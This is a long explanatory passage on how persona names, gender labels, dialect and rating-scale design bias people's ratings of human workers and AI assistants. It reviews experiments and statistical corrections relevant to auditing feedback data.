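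Larger bodies of data on teaching don't show one consistent bias either. The review *Evaluating Student Evaluations of Teaching* reports that meta-analyses have produced mixed evidence, but argues that they leave out too much to settle the matter. The evidence may be mixed partly because students differ in their biases. Ayllón, Lefgren and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Gender Discrimination and Disadvantage in Student Evaluations of Teaching*, estimated each student's bias from the gap between their ratings of men and women, adjusting for differences between instructors. After allowing for measurement error, they found significant variation between students, with systematic differences by gender and field of study.

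The two datasets that Boring and colleagues analysed fit this pattern. In the North Carolina course, the preference for the male identity came mainly from female students. In 23,001 evaluations from a French university, where nobody swapped names, male students preferred male instructors and female students showed little preference. A company that switched to a different group of raters might therefore change the size of the bias in its data, or who causes it, without changing its assistant.

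### When showing a woman's identity helped

In contrast, an experiment in South Korea found that revealing an adviser's gender led clients to leave more reviews and higher ratings, particularly when the adviser was a woman. The researchers report this result in *Online shoppers behave differently after chatting with staff of the opposite gender*, an article in The Conversation. They worked for seven months with a company that sells weight-management products and lets clients message its advisers with questions. The adviser replied within 24 hours and recommended a product, and the client could then leave a rating.

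Ratings were also higher when client and adviser were of opposite genders. *In online business, opposites attract — and increase sales* (Roddel, 2024) reports that this effect was much stronger for female clients with male advisers. Purchases, however, rose only for products that women recommended, and men bought significantly more of those than women did.

In a second experiment, with 2,710 customers, Chung and colleagues disclosed the ethnicity of the people handling complaints. The setting was Turkish, according to the Translational Research Center's summary of the research, *Two-Sided Impacts of Service Provider’s Identity Disclosure in e-Customer Service Platforms* (2026). Customers were more satisfied with providers from the majority group than with those from a minority. Minority customers were also less satisfied with providers of their own ethnicity. If raters behave the same way,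 recruiting raters from the group a persona suggests may not remove a penalty against it.

In *Are Women Blamed More for Giving Incorrect Financial Advice?*, Abel, Bomfim and colleagues (2024) gave participants real incentives to invest well in start-up companies and showed them recommendations from male or female professionals. Participants followed women's advice as often as men's before they knew how the investments had turned out.

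### Why the results differ

The experiments compared different things, measured different outcomes and counted different people.

| | What differed | Outcome | Whose responses counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues | Female or male first name | Purchase within 48 hours | Everyone who opened a chat | Half as many purchases under female names |
| MacNell and colleagues | Female or male identity | Ratings of teaching | 43 of the 47 students who finished | Lower ratings under the female identity, but fragile |
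| Korean platform | Gender shown or hidden | Ratings and purchases | For ratings, clients who chose to leave one | Higher ratings when shown, especially for women |
| Chung and colleagues, second experiment | Majority or minority ethnicity | Satisfaction | 2,710 customers | Higher satisfaction with the majority group |
| Abel and colleagues | Female or male adviser | Following investment advice | A nationally representative sample | No difference before outcomes were known |

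Showing an agent's gender also suggests that the agent is a person. *The Power of Identity Cues in Text-Based Customer Service* reports that cues to an agent's identity made customers more willing to engage, mainly by reassuring unsure customers that the agent was human. Some of the higher ratings in Korea may have come from the same reassurance. An AI assistant called Emily can't honestly provide it, so this part of the effect may not carry over. Auditors should compare Emily with Michael as well as with an unnamed assistant, because otherwise they could mistake a preference for named assistants for a preference for women.

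The Korean ratings were also optional, and revealing the adviser's gender changed how many people left one. That can raise the average even if nobody changes their opinion. Suppose that half of 1,000 clients would give five stars and half would give three. If a tenth of each group leaves a rating, the average is 4.0. If seeing the adviser's gender makes the happier clients twice as likely to leave a rating, there will be 100 five-star ratings and 50 three-star ratings, and the average rises to 4.33. The same can happen with a thumbs-up button, so an audit of users' ratings has to correct for who leaves one. The problem is much smaller when nearly everyone responds, as in the North Carolina course.

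Neither explanation accounts for the purchases. Sales counted whether or not the customer left a rating. The Korean company compared showing an agent's gender with hiding it, but sales rose only for products that women recommended, so women still gained relative to men. At the travel agency, by contrast, women lost half their sales.

The customers' own genders don't obviously explain this either. Men in Korea bought more from women, but in the 102 travel agency chats where the customer gave a man's name, the purchase rate was 9.5 points lower when the agent's name was female, from a base of 28 percent. With so few chats, that could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that customers buy more from the opposite gender.

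The remaining explanations are mostly the task and the country. Clients may trust women more about diet and men more about travel, much as American employers favoured women for some jobs and men for others. Or customers in South Korea may differ from those in Africa, though the travel agency's customers outside Africa penalized female names at least as much as those within it. The two experiments differ in too many ways to separate these possibilities. Researchers can test these explanations better with an AI assistant, since the same users ask it about diets, flights and investments, and an experimenter can change the assistant's name for each topic.

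## Rating scales that changed the size of the gap

Whether people rate with stars, points out of ten or a thumbs up or down affects how much bias appears in their ratings. Two organisations changed their rating scales for their own reasons, which gave researchers natural experiments. In both cases, a gap between groups of workers disappeared after the change.

### From five stars to a thumb

In *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality*, Botelho, Jun, Humes and DeCelles (2025) studied a platform in the United States and Canada that sends workers to do jobs in people's homes. Customers rated each job from one to five stars until the platform switched to a thumbs up or down without announcing the change. The data covered 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*.

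Under the old star-rating system, white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. Rotman Insights Hub's *When star ratings turn sour* reports that white workers got five stars 86.9 percent of the time and non-white workers 83.4 percent. The platform used average ratings to set each worker's share of the revenue, so small differences in ratings affected pay. Non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned.

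After the switch, both groups got a thumbs up about 95 percent of the time, according to the Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Changing the five star rating scale can eliminate effects of racism*. Rice Business reports 95.9 percent for white workers and 95.4 percent for non-white workers. Among workers who joined after the switch, the researchers found no racial difference in earnings for the same job.

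The switch changed the question as well as the number of options. According to Rotman Insights Hub, the new system asked customers whether they would use the worker again. A customer might think a plumber's work deserved four stars and still be happy to rehire the plumber, so the new question could have reduced the gap even if the platform had kept five stars.

The team therefore ran online experiments in which participants rated equally good work by white and non-white workers. The researchers' own account, *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, reports that under five stars, low ratings for non-white workers came more often from people with "modern racist beliefs", meaning a reluctance to acknowledge racial inequality. These beliefs had less influence on thumbs ratings. In another version, participants used five stars but were told to consider only whether the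 work was good or bad. Among participants with stronger racist beliefs, those given this instruction rated non-white workers more favourably than those who weren't. In the Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*, DeCelles calls this "the most interesting discovery", because it suggests that the question people ask themselves matters as well as the rating scale.

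The proposed explanation is that a mildly prejudiced customer can take one star off a five-star rating and still believe they gave a good rating. With only two options, the same customer would have to call good work bad to penalize the worker. The researchers studied only male workers, so they don't know whether a two-option scale would help women in the same way.

### The perfect 10

Rivera and Tilcsik (2019), in *Scaling Down Inequality*, studied a professional school at a large North American university that replaced its 10-point scale for rating instructors with a 6-point one. Rotman Insights Hub's *Can we fix unconscious bias in hiring?* gives the results for the subjects with the most male instructors. On the 10-point scale, men got the top score in 31.4 percent of ratings and women in 19.5 percent. On the 6-point scale, the figures were 41.2 percent for men and 41.7 percent for women.

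Suzuki (鈴木, 2020) notes in *消えた格差*, a Japanese review of the study, that Rivera and Tilcsik also compared the same instructors teaching the same courses before and after the change. Only the women's ratings rose, which suggests that the increase was not simply due to better women teachers being hired after the change.

They then ran a survey experiment in which every participant read the same lecture transcript. They randomly varied the instructor's stated gender and whether participants rated the lecture out of 10 or out of 6. The supposedly female instructor got significantly lower ratings out of 10 but not out of 6. This design is close to an audit of AI answers because participants judged a fixed text, with only a label to suggest who had produced it.

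Rivera and Tilcsik offer two explanations for the larger gender gap on the 10-point scale. First, a 10-point scale lets people distinguish a brilliant performance from a very good one, and Tilcsik argues that gender bias is strongest in such fine distinctions. Second, people associate a 10 with perfection, and common stereotypes associate brilliance with men. A 6 on a 6-point scale has no such associations, so students can give it to any very good teacher. The researchers caution that changing the scale limits how much bias people can express but doesn't eliminate the bias.

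### What a coarse scale can hide

The measured gap can shrink even if people's opinions stay the same. Suppose people's opinions of an assistant's answers follow a bell curve, and they press thumbs up whenever their opinion exceeds some threshold. If a female name lowers every opinion by 0.1 standard deviations, the share of thumbs up falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − 0.1). As before, Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into a position on the curve.

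| Thumbs up without the penalty | Thumbs up with it | Gap | Increase in thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.0% | 4.0 points | 8% |
| 80% | 77.1% | 2.9 points | 15% |
| 95% | 93.9% | 1.1 points | 22% |
| 98% | 97.5% | 0.5 points | 27% |

The penalty is the same in every row. With a threshold at the median, many opinions lie just above it, and a small penalty pushes them below. When 98 percent of answers pass, few opinions are close enough to the threshold for the penalty to push them below it. An auditor would need about 2,500 ratings per name for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap in the first row, and about 12,000 for the gap in the last row.

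The smaller gap may be at least as serious. An assistant with the female name would get 8 percent more thumbs down in the first row and 27 percent more in the last. In logits, the gap grows from 0.16 to 0.24.

Education researchers know this problem from exams with a pass mark. Education Week (2008) reported that New York's mayor celebrated the city's progress in catching up with its suburbs. In seventh-grade maths, the pass rate had risen from 73 to 83 percent in suburban Westchester and from 43 to 58 percent in the Bronx, so the gap in pass rates had narrowed from 30 percentage points to 25. But the gap in average scores had widened from 28 points to 30.

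Ho and Reardon (2012), in *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories*, describe a standard correction:

gap in standard deviations = Φ⁻¹(pass rate of group A) − Φ⁻¹(pass rate of group B)

For the New York figures, this gives 0.79 in the first year and 0.75 in the second, so most of the apparent progress disappears. The correction assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread. Ho and Reardon show that with real test data, the correction can give quite different results depending on the pass mark.

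Applying the correction to the home-services platform suggests that the threshold explains much of the improvement. The five-star rates of 86.9 and 83.4 percent imply a gap of 0.15 standard deviations. If that gap had persisted when 95.9 percent of white workers got a thumbs up, 94.4 percent of non-white workers would have got one. The difference in top ratings would then have fallen from 3.5 percentage points to 1.5 with no change in anyone's opinion. It fell to 0.5, so customers may also have become less biased when they only had to judge whether the work was good. The experiment with instructions doesn't show whether they did, because people who ask only whether work is good may give five stars to work they would otherwise have given four, which also lowers the threshold.

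The university's results are harder to explain this way. Top marks became more common, but at 41 percent they were closer to the middle of the curve, where a fixed penalty makes the largest difference in percentage points. The old rates imply a gap of 0.37 standard deviations. If that gap had persisted, about 27.5 percent of the women's ratings would have been 6s, and the difference in top marks would have grown from 12 percentage points to 14 instead of disappearing.

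The students may still have been biased. If they had mostly marked women down from 10 to 9, and would have given a 6 on the new scale in place of either grade, the new scale would have hidden the difference. The results are therefore evidence against a penalty of the same size at every level, but they are consistent with one that applies only at the very top.

The platform based the home-services workers' pay on the ratings themselves, so it hardly matters to them whether the bias disappeared or just stopped showing in the ratings. The difference matters more to an AI company, because a bias that doesn't appear in its thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings may reappear when it asks for scores out of seven.

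### The cost of fewer options

Coarse ratings also hide real differences in quality. Lambin and Palikot (2026), in *Fighting discrimination with reputation*, studied BlaBlaCar, a French platform on which drivers sell seats on long car journeys. BlaBlaCar replaced thumbs ratings with five grades in 2014 and changed the grades' labels in 2016. The researchers measured how well a single rating under each system predicted the warmth of the driver's next ten written reviews. A thumbs rating explained 0.5 percent of the variation in warmth, the first set of five grades 2.1 percent, and the relabelled set 3.7 percent.

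The last improvement came without adding any options. The two best grades had been "Extraordinaire" and "Parfait", which mean almost the same thing and together made up 93 percent of ratings. As with the perfect 10, this suggests that the meaning of the top grade matters as well as the number of grades.

More informative ratings also helped drivers from ethnic minorities on BlaBlaCar. New minority drivers earned 11.6 percent less than comparable drivers, but the gap became small after about twenty reviews. Lambin and Palikot estimate that passengers expected new minority drivers to deserve a rating of 3.06 out of 5, but those who rode with them gave 4.92 on average. In a simulation, noisier reviews widened the gap in drivers' expected long-run profits from €32.7 to €39.1, and more precise reviews narrowed it to €26.0.

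This doesn't contradict the home-services result, because the bias entered at a different point. BlaBlaCar passengers judged drivers by their names and photos before the ride, and reviews corrected their expectations. On the home-services platform, the ratings themselves were biased. A rater who scores an answer after reading it from an assistant called Emily is in the same position as a home-services customer, so fewer options might reduce the bias. But the developer still needs the ratings to distinguish good answers from mediocre ones. As a compromise, *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* suggests asking several well-defined questions with two options each. For an AI answer, the questions might be whether it was correct and whether it addressed what the user asked.

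### Thumbs, scores and comparisons for AI answers

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that a thumbs up can mean different things to different people. On the bell curve, raters have different thresholds for giving a thumbs up, so two equally biased raters can show gaps of different sizes.

The threshold for giving a thumbs up may also depend on what people are doing. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on developing a chatbot in public use, found that the ratio of positive to negative ratings differed substantially between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. An auditor who compares percentages might therefore conclude that users are more biased in one activity, when they only give thumbs up less freely there.

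Hearts are an extreme case. In the data from Han and colleagues, only about one message in a thousand got one. If users' opinions of messages followed a bell curve and only the top thousandth got hearts, a penalty of 0.1 standard deviations would reduce the rate to about 0.7 in a thousand. The gap would be only 0.03 percentage points, but the assistant would lose 29 percent of its hearts. The calculation is only illustrative, because few real distributions follow a bell curve that far from the middle.

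Raters can treat even a scale with more points as a thumbs up or thumbs down. In the pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains AI to ask good questions about research, annotators using a scale from 1 to 5 gave a 1 or a 5 more than 85 percent of the time. An auditor should check which points raters use before assuming that a scale can capture small penalties.

Which of two answers people prefer can depend on whether they score each one or choose between them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people score answers from 1 to 7 and separately had people choose between pairs of them, with ties allowed. The two methods agreed in only 41 percent of 500 comparisons. Many of the mismatches involved a tie under one method, but in 14 percent of all comparisons, people chose the answer with the lower score. Some of the disagreement is noise, since an individual's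 choices agreed with the majority of three other people only 63 percent of the time. But raters also seemed to apply different standards under each method. In one case, people comparing two answers preferred the denser one because the other was dull, while people scoring them separately marked the denser one down for being dense and not following the instructions.

The rating method also affected which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on scores, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from the same assistant. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model improved the assistant's win rate against a reference system by 11.2 points and the score-trained model improved it by 5.3. When people judged by scores, the improvements were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.

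An audit result therefore holds for the form of feedback the auditor measured. If a company finds no gap between Emily and Michael in thumbs ratings, it still has to test the 1-to-7 scores and comparisons it uses for training, with the wording and labels its raters see.

When raters compare two answers, the strength of their preference matters too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days. They chose the same answer 73.9 percent of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 58.6 percent if they had called it slightly better. When two answers appear under different names, a small bias is most likely to change the choice if the answers seem about equally good. Some companies discard such comparisons, as Anthropic did with its workers' weakest preferences, so an audit that includes them could overstate the bias in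 the data the company keeps.

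## AI partners labelled male or female

The chat agents, teachers and tradespeople in these studies were real people, or the people judging them thought so. Raters know that an assistant called Emily is software, so its name can bias their ratings only if they attach a gender to it anyway and let that affect how they treat it. Many people attach little or no gender to a text-only AI unless prompted, but in one experiment a short gender label changed people's behaviour a great deal.

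### Whether a text assistant seems male or female

In *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female*, Wong and Kim (2023) asked 1,552 people across five studies about ChatGPT's gender. In some of the studies, participants first watched a short video of ChatGPT at work. When they had to choose between male and female, 75 percent chose male. In another group, which could also choose "neutral", 93 percent did, 7 percent chose male and nobody chose female. The 75 percent figure is therefore largely a result of the question, which gave people no way to say that they saw no gender.

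People did lean towards seeing ChatGPT as male in a less direct test. Wong and Kim asked 400 people to give ChatGPT a human first name, then asked which gender went with it. Of the names that people considered male or female, 81 percent were male. The most popular was Chad, perhaps because it sounds like "ChatGPT", but the share was still 78 percent without the names beginning with "Ch". The lean depended on what ChatGPT was doing. People who watched it comfort a user rated it slightly more female than male.

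More recent evidence points to a similar weak lean toward male. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Among those who used chatbots at least weekly, 47 percent saw them as ungendered, 25 percent as more male than female, and 16 percent as more female than male. The rest saw both genders or weren't sure. Some of these impressions may come from voices, but 87 percent of regular users mainly got replies in text.

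*A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) tested how masculine or feminine people find the text itself. In October 2026, 1,060 Americans each had up to five three-minute chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5, knowing that they were talking to an AI. A hidden instruction told the model how masculine or feminine to be, from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine), and participants rated it on the same scale. Average ratings followed the instructions but stayed closer to the middle. Models told to be neither masculine nor feminine averaged 2.73, about a quarter of a point to the masculine side of the midpoint. The researchers caution that this doesn't measure how people see a model that has no such instruction.

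The subject of the chat also affected how masculine the models seemed. People found models with masculine instructions most masculine on sport and least masculine on relationships. One participant thought a model with the "very feminine" instruction came across as a little masculine because its knowledge of mixed martial arts reminded them of male relatives.

An unnamed assistant is therefore not a perfectly neutral comparison. If some raters already picture it as a man, comparing Emily with it partly compares a woman with a man, and more so on some topics than others.

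Telling the model to act male or female would make for a worse audit, because it changes the answers. In the transcripts that Fadaei and colleagues describe, feminine instructions produced longer messages with words like "sweetie" and "aww", and masculine instructions produced short, direct ones. Some participants found the feminine style annoying, and some found the masculine style rude. Since people tend to score longer answers higher, ratings of the two styles could differ even if raters didn't care about gender.

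### Cooperating with a labelled partner

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, tested whether a label alone changes how people treat an AI. They had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The paper's 2024 preprint gives the payoffs. Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 100 and the other got nothing. Defecting earned a player 30 points more whatever the partner did, but two defectors ended up worse off than two cooperators.

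Participants met a new partner in each round. An icon and a line of text described the partner as a human or an AI bot, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. The researchers drew the partners' moves at random, so the moves did not depend on the label. Participants chose their own move and predicted their partner's.

| Partner's gender label | Cooperation with a "human" | Cooperation with an "AI" |
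|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |
| All four labels together | 50.7% | 47.8% |

For AI partners, the gap between the female and male labels was almost 15 points, or 0.59 logits. That is about five times the racial gap in the large American hiring audit and nearly as large as the gap at the travel agency, though here participants favoured the female label. It may be more accurate to say that they disfavoured the male label, since they treated non-binary partners and those without a gender much as they treated female ones.

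The paper also concludes that people treated female-labelled AI worse than female-labelled humans. The 7-point difference in the first row of the table is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.038). But the researchers made the same comparison for all four labels, and if being human or AI made no difference, at least one of four independent comparisons would produce a p-value that low about 14 percent of the time. A test across all the labels found no significant difference (p = 0.49). The extra penalty for female AI may therefore be due to chance, although the evidence for the gender gap among AI partners is solid.

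### Exploitation or expectation?

The predictions help explain why people defected. Bazazi and colleagues count it as exploitation when participants defect against a partner they expect to cooperate, and mostly as distrust when they expect the partner to defect. Across human and AI partners, exploitation accounted for 49 percent of defections against female-labelled partners and 18 percent of those against male-labelled ones, and distrust accounted for the rest.

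These figures make it sound as though people took advantage of women more readily. But people can only exploit a partner they expect to cooperate, and they expected it of women far more often. The published percentages are enough to work out how often:

| Share of all rounds | Female label | Male label |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cooperation and cooperated | 52.9% | 29.0% |
| Expected cooperation and defected | 20.1% | 11.1% |
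| Expected cooperation, total | 73.0% | 40.1% |
| Defected when expecting cooperation | 27.6% | 27.7% |

The last row divides the second row by the third. When participants expected a partner to cooperate, they exploited that partner 28 percent of the time under either label. On this reading, the label changed what people expected but had almost no effect on how they treated a partner they trusted. The calculation is limited because it combines human and AI partners, and because some participants may have adjusted their predictions to justify a choice they had already made.

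Being an AI seems to have had a different effect from being labelled female. People cooperated with AI and human partners at similar rates, but exploitation made up 41 percent of defections against AIs and 30 percent of those against humans. This is consistent with a meta-analysis, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), which found that people behave less generously towards artificial agents than towards humans and think them less competent and likeable.

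The Prisoner's Dilemma paper gives conflicting accounts of distrust. Its summary reports more distrust of male-labelled AI than of male-labelled humans, but its results section reports that distrust was most frequent toward male humans. A press release from LMU, *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025), describes the distrust as similar for both, which is probably the safer conclusion.

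Female players cooperated with AI partners 52 percent of the time and male players 43 percent, and only the men cooperated less with AI than with humans. With human partners, women favoured other women more than the general preference for female partners would predict. As in the teaching data, the bias may depend on who the raters are.

### When people rate a labelled AI

Two experiments on AI managers come closer to a rating task. The more recent is *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, for which Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026) recruited 1,157 people to solve a puzzle online with other participants. They were told that an AI manager would pick the best player for a £0.50 bonus, but the choice was random. A short text referred to the manager as "she", "he" or "the manager", and described it as either confident and capable or hesitant and in need of guidance. After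 learning who had won, participants rated the manager's fairness, trustworthiness, competence and leadership, how good a teammate it would be, and how willing they were to work with it.

The gender label had no significant effect on any of the six ratings. Participants had evidently read the text, because the description of the manager's ability affected four of the ratings. Whether the manager had awarded them the bonus affected all six, and far more strongly.

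This is the best available evidence that a text label can leave ratings unchanged, but it doesn't rule out a small bias. About 390 people saw each label, so a direct comparison of "she" and "he" has roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, but less than a 30 percent chance of detecting one of 0.1. A gap of 0.1 would matter to a developer because it could noticeably increase an assistant's share of thumbs down.

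An earlier experiment from the same group had a different result. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2025) gave 556 Americans a similar puzzle and a manager labelled as human or AI, and as male, female or neither. Participants rated the managers about equally before the bonus. Those who then missed out on it lowered their ratings most for female AI managers.

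That result is less certain than it appears. The differences between managers were statistically significant only among men, and only about 30 men per manager received no bonus. An auditor would need a direct comparison of the female AI with the male AI, but the main analysis compares each manager who withheld the bonus with a male human who awarded it. Participants also saw a picture of the manager along with the label, so they may not have been reacting to the label.

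Pictures seem to affect ratings, but not in a consistent direction. In their second experiment, Han, Cui and Yasseri replaced the text with computer-generated faces. Participants now rated feminine-looking managers as more competent and trustworthy than masculine-looking ones, particularly after winning the bonus. Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026), in *The design of neutrality*, had 359 people rate nine avatar faces and found no significant effect of the avatar's gender alone. But participants' answers to a sexism questionnaire predicted their ratings, and some of these effects depended on whether the avatar looked male or female. As in the hiring audit, the average may hide opposing gender biases among raters.

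A name may also change ratings by making the assistant seem more human. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, a meta-analysis of 142 papers on text chatbots, found that human-like features improved people's responses by 0.36 standard deviations on average. That average covers all human-like features, and a name alone probably has a smaller effect. If a name had the full effect, a randomly chosen rating of the named assistant would be higher than one of the unnamed assistant about 60 percent of the time, whether the name was Emily or Michael.

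### Predicting scores from a game

Hiring experiments left open whether people would ignore a name that doesn't belong to a person. The Prisoner's Dilemma study shows that people don't always ignore such labels, since a one-line label changed how often they cooperated with what they believed was a bot. But the study is a poor guide to how much a label would change the score of a written answer, or even in which direction.

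The players couldn't talk to the partner or see its past moves, so they had little besides the label to judge it by. A rater, by contrast, has the whole answer to judge. In the manager experiment, where people also had a description and a result to react to, the label made no detectable difference.

Another difference is that players in the game guess whether their partner will be kind, while raters are supposed to judge whether an answer is good. A common stereotype holds that women are warmer and men more competent, so the same person might expect Emily to cooperate and still give more credit to Michael's explanation of a tax rule. Female labels helped AI partners in the game, but they could lower ratings on technical questions while still raising them on emotional ones.

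The design probably made gender more noticeable than it would be in a real product, where a user normally sees one assistant name for months. Each participant made about eight decisions, judging by the published margins of error, and the partner's label changed along the way. Someone who sees "female AI bot" straight after "male human" may well guess what the experiment is about. The researchers also ran the game in July 2023, when most people had much less experience of chatbots than they do now.

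None of these experiments had people score the same written answer under a male and a female name, so the size of that effect is still unknown. The game results suggest that if labels work mainly by changing what people expect, they should matter most when raters can't judge an answer themselves, as with a diagnosis or a point of contract law, and least when they can run the code or check the arithmetic.

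## Assistants that answer in African American English or queer slang

Dialect is harder for a rater to overlook than a name at the top of a chat window, because it runs through the whole answer. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) tested how people react when an assistant talks the way their own community does. They recruited 498 speakers of African American English (AAE) and 487 people who use queer slang, all in the United States. Each participant got suggestions from two assistants, one using standard American English and the other using the participant's own variety.

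Many Black Americans speak African American English (AAE), which has consistent grammatical rules. For example, "She be working late" means she regularly works late. Queer slang is mostly vocabulary. Much of it comes from drag performers and Black LGBTQ+ communities, and people usually pick it up later in life.

Speakers of African American English trusted and relied more on the assistant that didn't use their dialect, and users of queer slang had no overall preference. The researchers had expected both groups to trust and rely more on the assistant that talked like them.

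### Suggestions with the answers left out

Participants watched two short videos, one of people passing basketballs and one of a card trick, then answered ten questions about each. The researchers picked questions that other people had found difficult, such as what colour watch the woman was wearing. Each question came with a suggestion that stopped just before the answer, such as "Of course, I think it's..." or "Fa sho, I feel like it's...". Participants chose either to use the suggestion or to work out the answer themselves.

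Reliance was the share of questions on which a participant chose the suggestion. The researchers told participants they would gain points for using a correct suggestion, lose points for using a wrong one, and get nothing for declining. The researchers never calculated any points, but telling participants this gave them a reason to think before accepting a suggestion.

Participants never saw an answer, so they could judge the assistant only by how it talked. If persona cues matter most when people can't check an answer, this experiment should produce a large effect, but it doesn't measure how people would score a complete answer.

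The suggestions came from templates rather than a live assistant. The researchers collected polite openings from nine language models and combined them with expressions of moderate confidence, such as "I'm fairly certain it's". GPT-4 then translated the results into AAE, using interview transcripts and tweets as examples. For queer slang, it wrote greetings in the style of the drag performers RuPaul, Trixie and Katya, and the entertainer T.S. Madison.

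Five crowdworkers checked each phrase by choosing from a list which dialect it sounded like. The researchers kept phrases that at least four of the five matched to the intended variety. People of any background could check the AAE phrases, so the check shows that the phrases were recognizable as AAE. It doesn't show that AAE speakers would say them, since a caricature could easily pass.

### A small gap in behaviour and a large one in preference

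In the table, d is the difference between the two assistants' scores divided by the standard deviation. Social presence means a sense of human warmth and sociability.

| | AAE speakers | Users of queer slang |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the standard version | 72.0% | 71.2% |
| Reliance on their own variety | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| Difference in reliance | d = 0.12, favouring standard | d = 0.08, not significant |
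| Trust | d = 0.19, favouring standard | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction | d = 0.20, favouring standard | No clear difference |
| Frustration | d = 0.22, less with standard | d = 0.25, less with standard |
| Social presence | No clear difference | d = 0.23, more with slang |
| Preferred the standard version | 69.9% | 50.5% |

The last row is closest to the pairwise comparisons that companies use in training, because participants had to pick one of two assistants. AAE speakers preferred the standard version by 70 to 30 (d = 0.44), which is 0.84 logits and slightly more than the gap at the travel agency. The gap in their reliance was only about 0.17 logits. They still accepted 67 percent of the suggestions from the assistant they liked less, compared with 73 percent from the one they preferred.

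Reliance was 3.5 percentage points lower with dialect among AAE speakers and 2.5 points lower among users of queer slang. Judging by the published p-values, the one-point difference between these gaps has a standard error of about two points. It could easily be due to chance, so it isn't good evidence that dialect reduced reliance only among AAE speakers. The two groups did clearly differ in which assistant they said they preferred.

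### What changed besides the dialect

Basoah and colleagues suggest that the groups differed because AAE is closer to people's identity. Speakers often learn it at home as a first language, and they may feel that a machine has no right to it. But the two sets of phrases also differed. In the queer slang pairs, only the greeting changed, so "Hi friend, I'm fairly certain it's" became "Hi henny, I'm fairly certain it's". In the AAE pairs, the expression of confidence usually changed as well. For example, "Of course, I'm fairly certain it's" became "Fa sho, kinda certain it's", which sounds less certain.

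Changes in wording might explain the whole gap in reliance. In one of the ten AAE pairs, the translation replaced "I believe it's" with "I think it's", and in another it replaced "I would answer it's" with "I would say it's". In an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on suggestions beginning with the first pair of expressions 64 and 44 percent of the time, and on those beginning with the second pair 68 and 52 percent of the time. If those figures carried over, the two changes would lower average reliance by (20 + 16) / 10 = 3.6 points, close to the observed gap of 3.5. The match may be a coincidence, since people in the new experiment relied on suggestions more often in general. Still, the AAE results for reliance and trust can't be attributed to dialect alone.

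The AAE phrases were also more casual than the originals. An assistant that used a casual phrase in standard English, such as "Sure thing, I'm kinda certain it's", might have lost some trust too, but the experiment didn't test this.

The numerical results leave out anyone who didn't notice the difference in language. To be included, participants had to answer that the standard assistant did "not at all" sound like AAE or queer slang and that the other one "definitely" did. This check removed 99 of the 498 AAE speakers and 81 of the 487 users of queer slang. Bertrand and Mullainathan also dropped names that people didn't recognize as Black, but they did so before sending any applications. Dropping participants afterwards is riskier, since some may have failed the check because they thought the AAE was fake. The main result would survive even if all 99 excluded AAE speakers had preferred the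 AAE version, since 56 percent of the full group would still have preferred the standard one.

Participants also had a good idea of what the experiment was about, because the consent form mentioned the dialect and they had answered questions about their own use of it before watching the videos. An ordinary user who gives an answer a thumbs down has had no such prompting.

The experiment's biggest limitation for an audit is that every participant belonged to the group whose speech the assistant used. Most raters of an AAE-speaking assistant probably wouldn't speak AAE, and the experiment can't show whether they would find the assistant harder to follow, look down on it, or hesitate to criticize it.

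### Why participants preferred standard English

Some of the reasons AAE speakers gave for their choice sound like prejudice, and others sound like ordinary product criticism. One participant thought the AAE assistant sounded as if it didn't know "how to speak proper English". Another said it "sounds like a prank", and a third didn't like the idea of an AI using AAE, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. Others were delighted, including one who had never seen an AI use AAE before and found it "very relatable".

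Basoah and colleagues sorted the explanations of all 498 AAE speakers by theme. They labelled 8 comments about the AAE assistant "improper", 17 "unnatural", 13 "unserious" and 7 "disrespectful". In 44 comments, speakers said the AAE assistant resonated with them. Speakers praised the standard assistant more often, with 78 comments on how easy it was to understand and 58 on its formality.

Those 78 comments seem to give the most innocent reason for the preference, but they are ambiguous. The researchers' definition of "comprehensible" covers both being easy to understand and seeming more educated. Every participant had said they were confident in understanding AAE, and the suggestions were only a few words long, so difficulty following them is unlikely to explain much of the preference. Respelled words such as "wit" and "askin" may still take a little longer to read.

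Raters' explanations are also a poor guide to what influenced them, as the research on answer length showed. A rater who thinks AAE sounds uneducated might call the assistant unnatural because that is more polite, and one who felt mocked might write only that the other assistant was clearer.

Users of queer slang were more openly entertained. The researchers found positive emotions in 156 of their comments about the slang assistant, including "I enjoy being called diva!" But they labelled 34 comments as complaints about exaggerated slang and 26 as "disrespectful".

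### The case for calling it bias

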